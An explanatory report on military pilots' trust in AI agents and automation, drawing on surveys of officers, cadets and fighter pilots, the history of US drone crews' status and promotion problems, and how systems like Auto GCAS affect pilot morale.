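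Officers in the survey trusted a system more if it did not use lethal force, if humans supervised it and if it rarely misidentified targets. Their trust fell sharply when it carried out strikes on its own. They also gave weight to protecting civilians and friendly troops, mission success and compliance with international law. An agent that cues a shot and leaves the firing to the pilot would satisfy one of their main conditions, though the survey did not cover how they would feel about being the person who fires.

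In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 university students training to become officers. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with a system that misidentified targets if it contributed greatly to the mission. In 2024, Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who defended the minotaur argument, published *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*, which challenges the common assumption that junior personnel will simply trust AI in future wars.

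The cadets' answers do not show that younger pilots will be happier under machine direction. The cadets were rating imaginary systems and had not yet begun their careers. Neither group was a representative sample of the armed forces, and the surveys did not measure whether anybody would stay in a job under an AI.

Surveys of aircrew have concentrated on narrower systems. In a study published in 2016, Lyons and colleagues surveyed 142 operational fighter pilots about what led them to trust Auto GCAS. Pilots' trust in a system that occasionally prevents a crash is a poor guide to how they would feel about one that tells them how to fight. No published survey appears to have asked fighter pilots whether they would accept direction from an AI agent, or whether it would affect their decision to stay.

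### What drone crews reveal about pilots' identity

Drone crews have already been through a change in what it means to be a military pilot. They fly from a ground station, often thousands of kilometres from the aircraft, and for years they struggled for status, rest and promotion. Much of this difficulty came from how the US Air Force managed its people rather than from the machines.

In a survey of American drone crews reported in 2011, nearly half described high levels of operational stress. The main causes were long hours, frequent shift changes and too few staff. Demand for drone patrols had grown faster than the Air Force could train crews. These conditions would exhaust people in any job. More automation might have helped if it had let fewer people do the work.

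Drone pilots were also promoted less often. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, reported that 20 of 24 promotion boards since 2006 had promoted them at below-average rates. The Air Force said this was because commanders had often filled drone squadrons with their less competitive pilots. A reputation as a posting for weaker officers would have hurt morale among everyone who served there, even though the drones did not cause the low promotion rates. By 2016 the Air Force was offering drone pilots bonuses of up to $35,000 a year to stay.

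The dispute over drone operators' status was more about identity. In February 2013 the Pentagon created the Distinguished Warfare Medal, which drone operators could win without being in physical danger, and ranked it above the Bronze Star. Veterans' groups objected, and the Pentagon cancelled it two months later. Lushenko cites research by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, who found that soldiers who directed air strikes trusted crewed aircraft more than drones when ground forces were under fire. Drone operators disputed the finding.

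These arguments were mainly about danger and distance. A drone pilot gave up the physical risk but still flew the aircraft and took part in decisions about its weapons. A fighter pilot under an AI agent would be in almost the opposite position, because he would still face death or capture but give up some of the flying and tactical choices that set his profession apart. His colleagues might continue to respect his courage but think less of his skill.

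An air force could make that loss worse by managing its pilots badly, as happened with drones. If commanders sent their best pilots to aircraft without agents and their weakest to aircraft with them, the pilots who flew with agents would soon get a poor reputation. If they sent strong pilots to both, working with an agent might become a respected speciality, as the weapon systems officer's job is today.

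### Relief and confidence

A machine that keeps the pilot alive may also improve morale. A pilot who knows that Auto GCAS will recover the aircraft if he loses consciousness has less to fear, and his family may worry less.

This kind of confidence fits most easily with a machine that rarely acts. Auto GCAS intervenes so briefly that it takes little away from the pilot's sense of having flown the sortie. An agent that dodges missiles would offer similar reassurance, though the sickening manoeuvres of the Have Remy flights show that being rescued may be unpleasant. An agent that directs the whole fight might save even more lives, but it would make choices that the pilot used to make.

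A lighter workload can also bring relief, as some of the volunteers found when a robot planned their work. The benefit to a pilot's morale would depend on what he did with the attention he saved. If he used it to lead the formation or judge whether a target was hostile, he might feel promoted. If the agent also made those decisions and left him to monitor it, he could become bored.

The relief would also depend on the agent's record. Pilots in a squadron hear quickly when the software saves a colleague or puts one in danger. The purpose of Auto GCAS was easy to see, because a pilot who wakes up in a climbing jet knows he would have hit the ground without it. But when an agent turns a pilot away from a fight, he may land without knowing whether it saved his life or kept him from winning.
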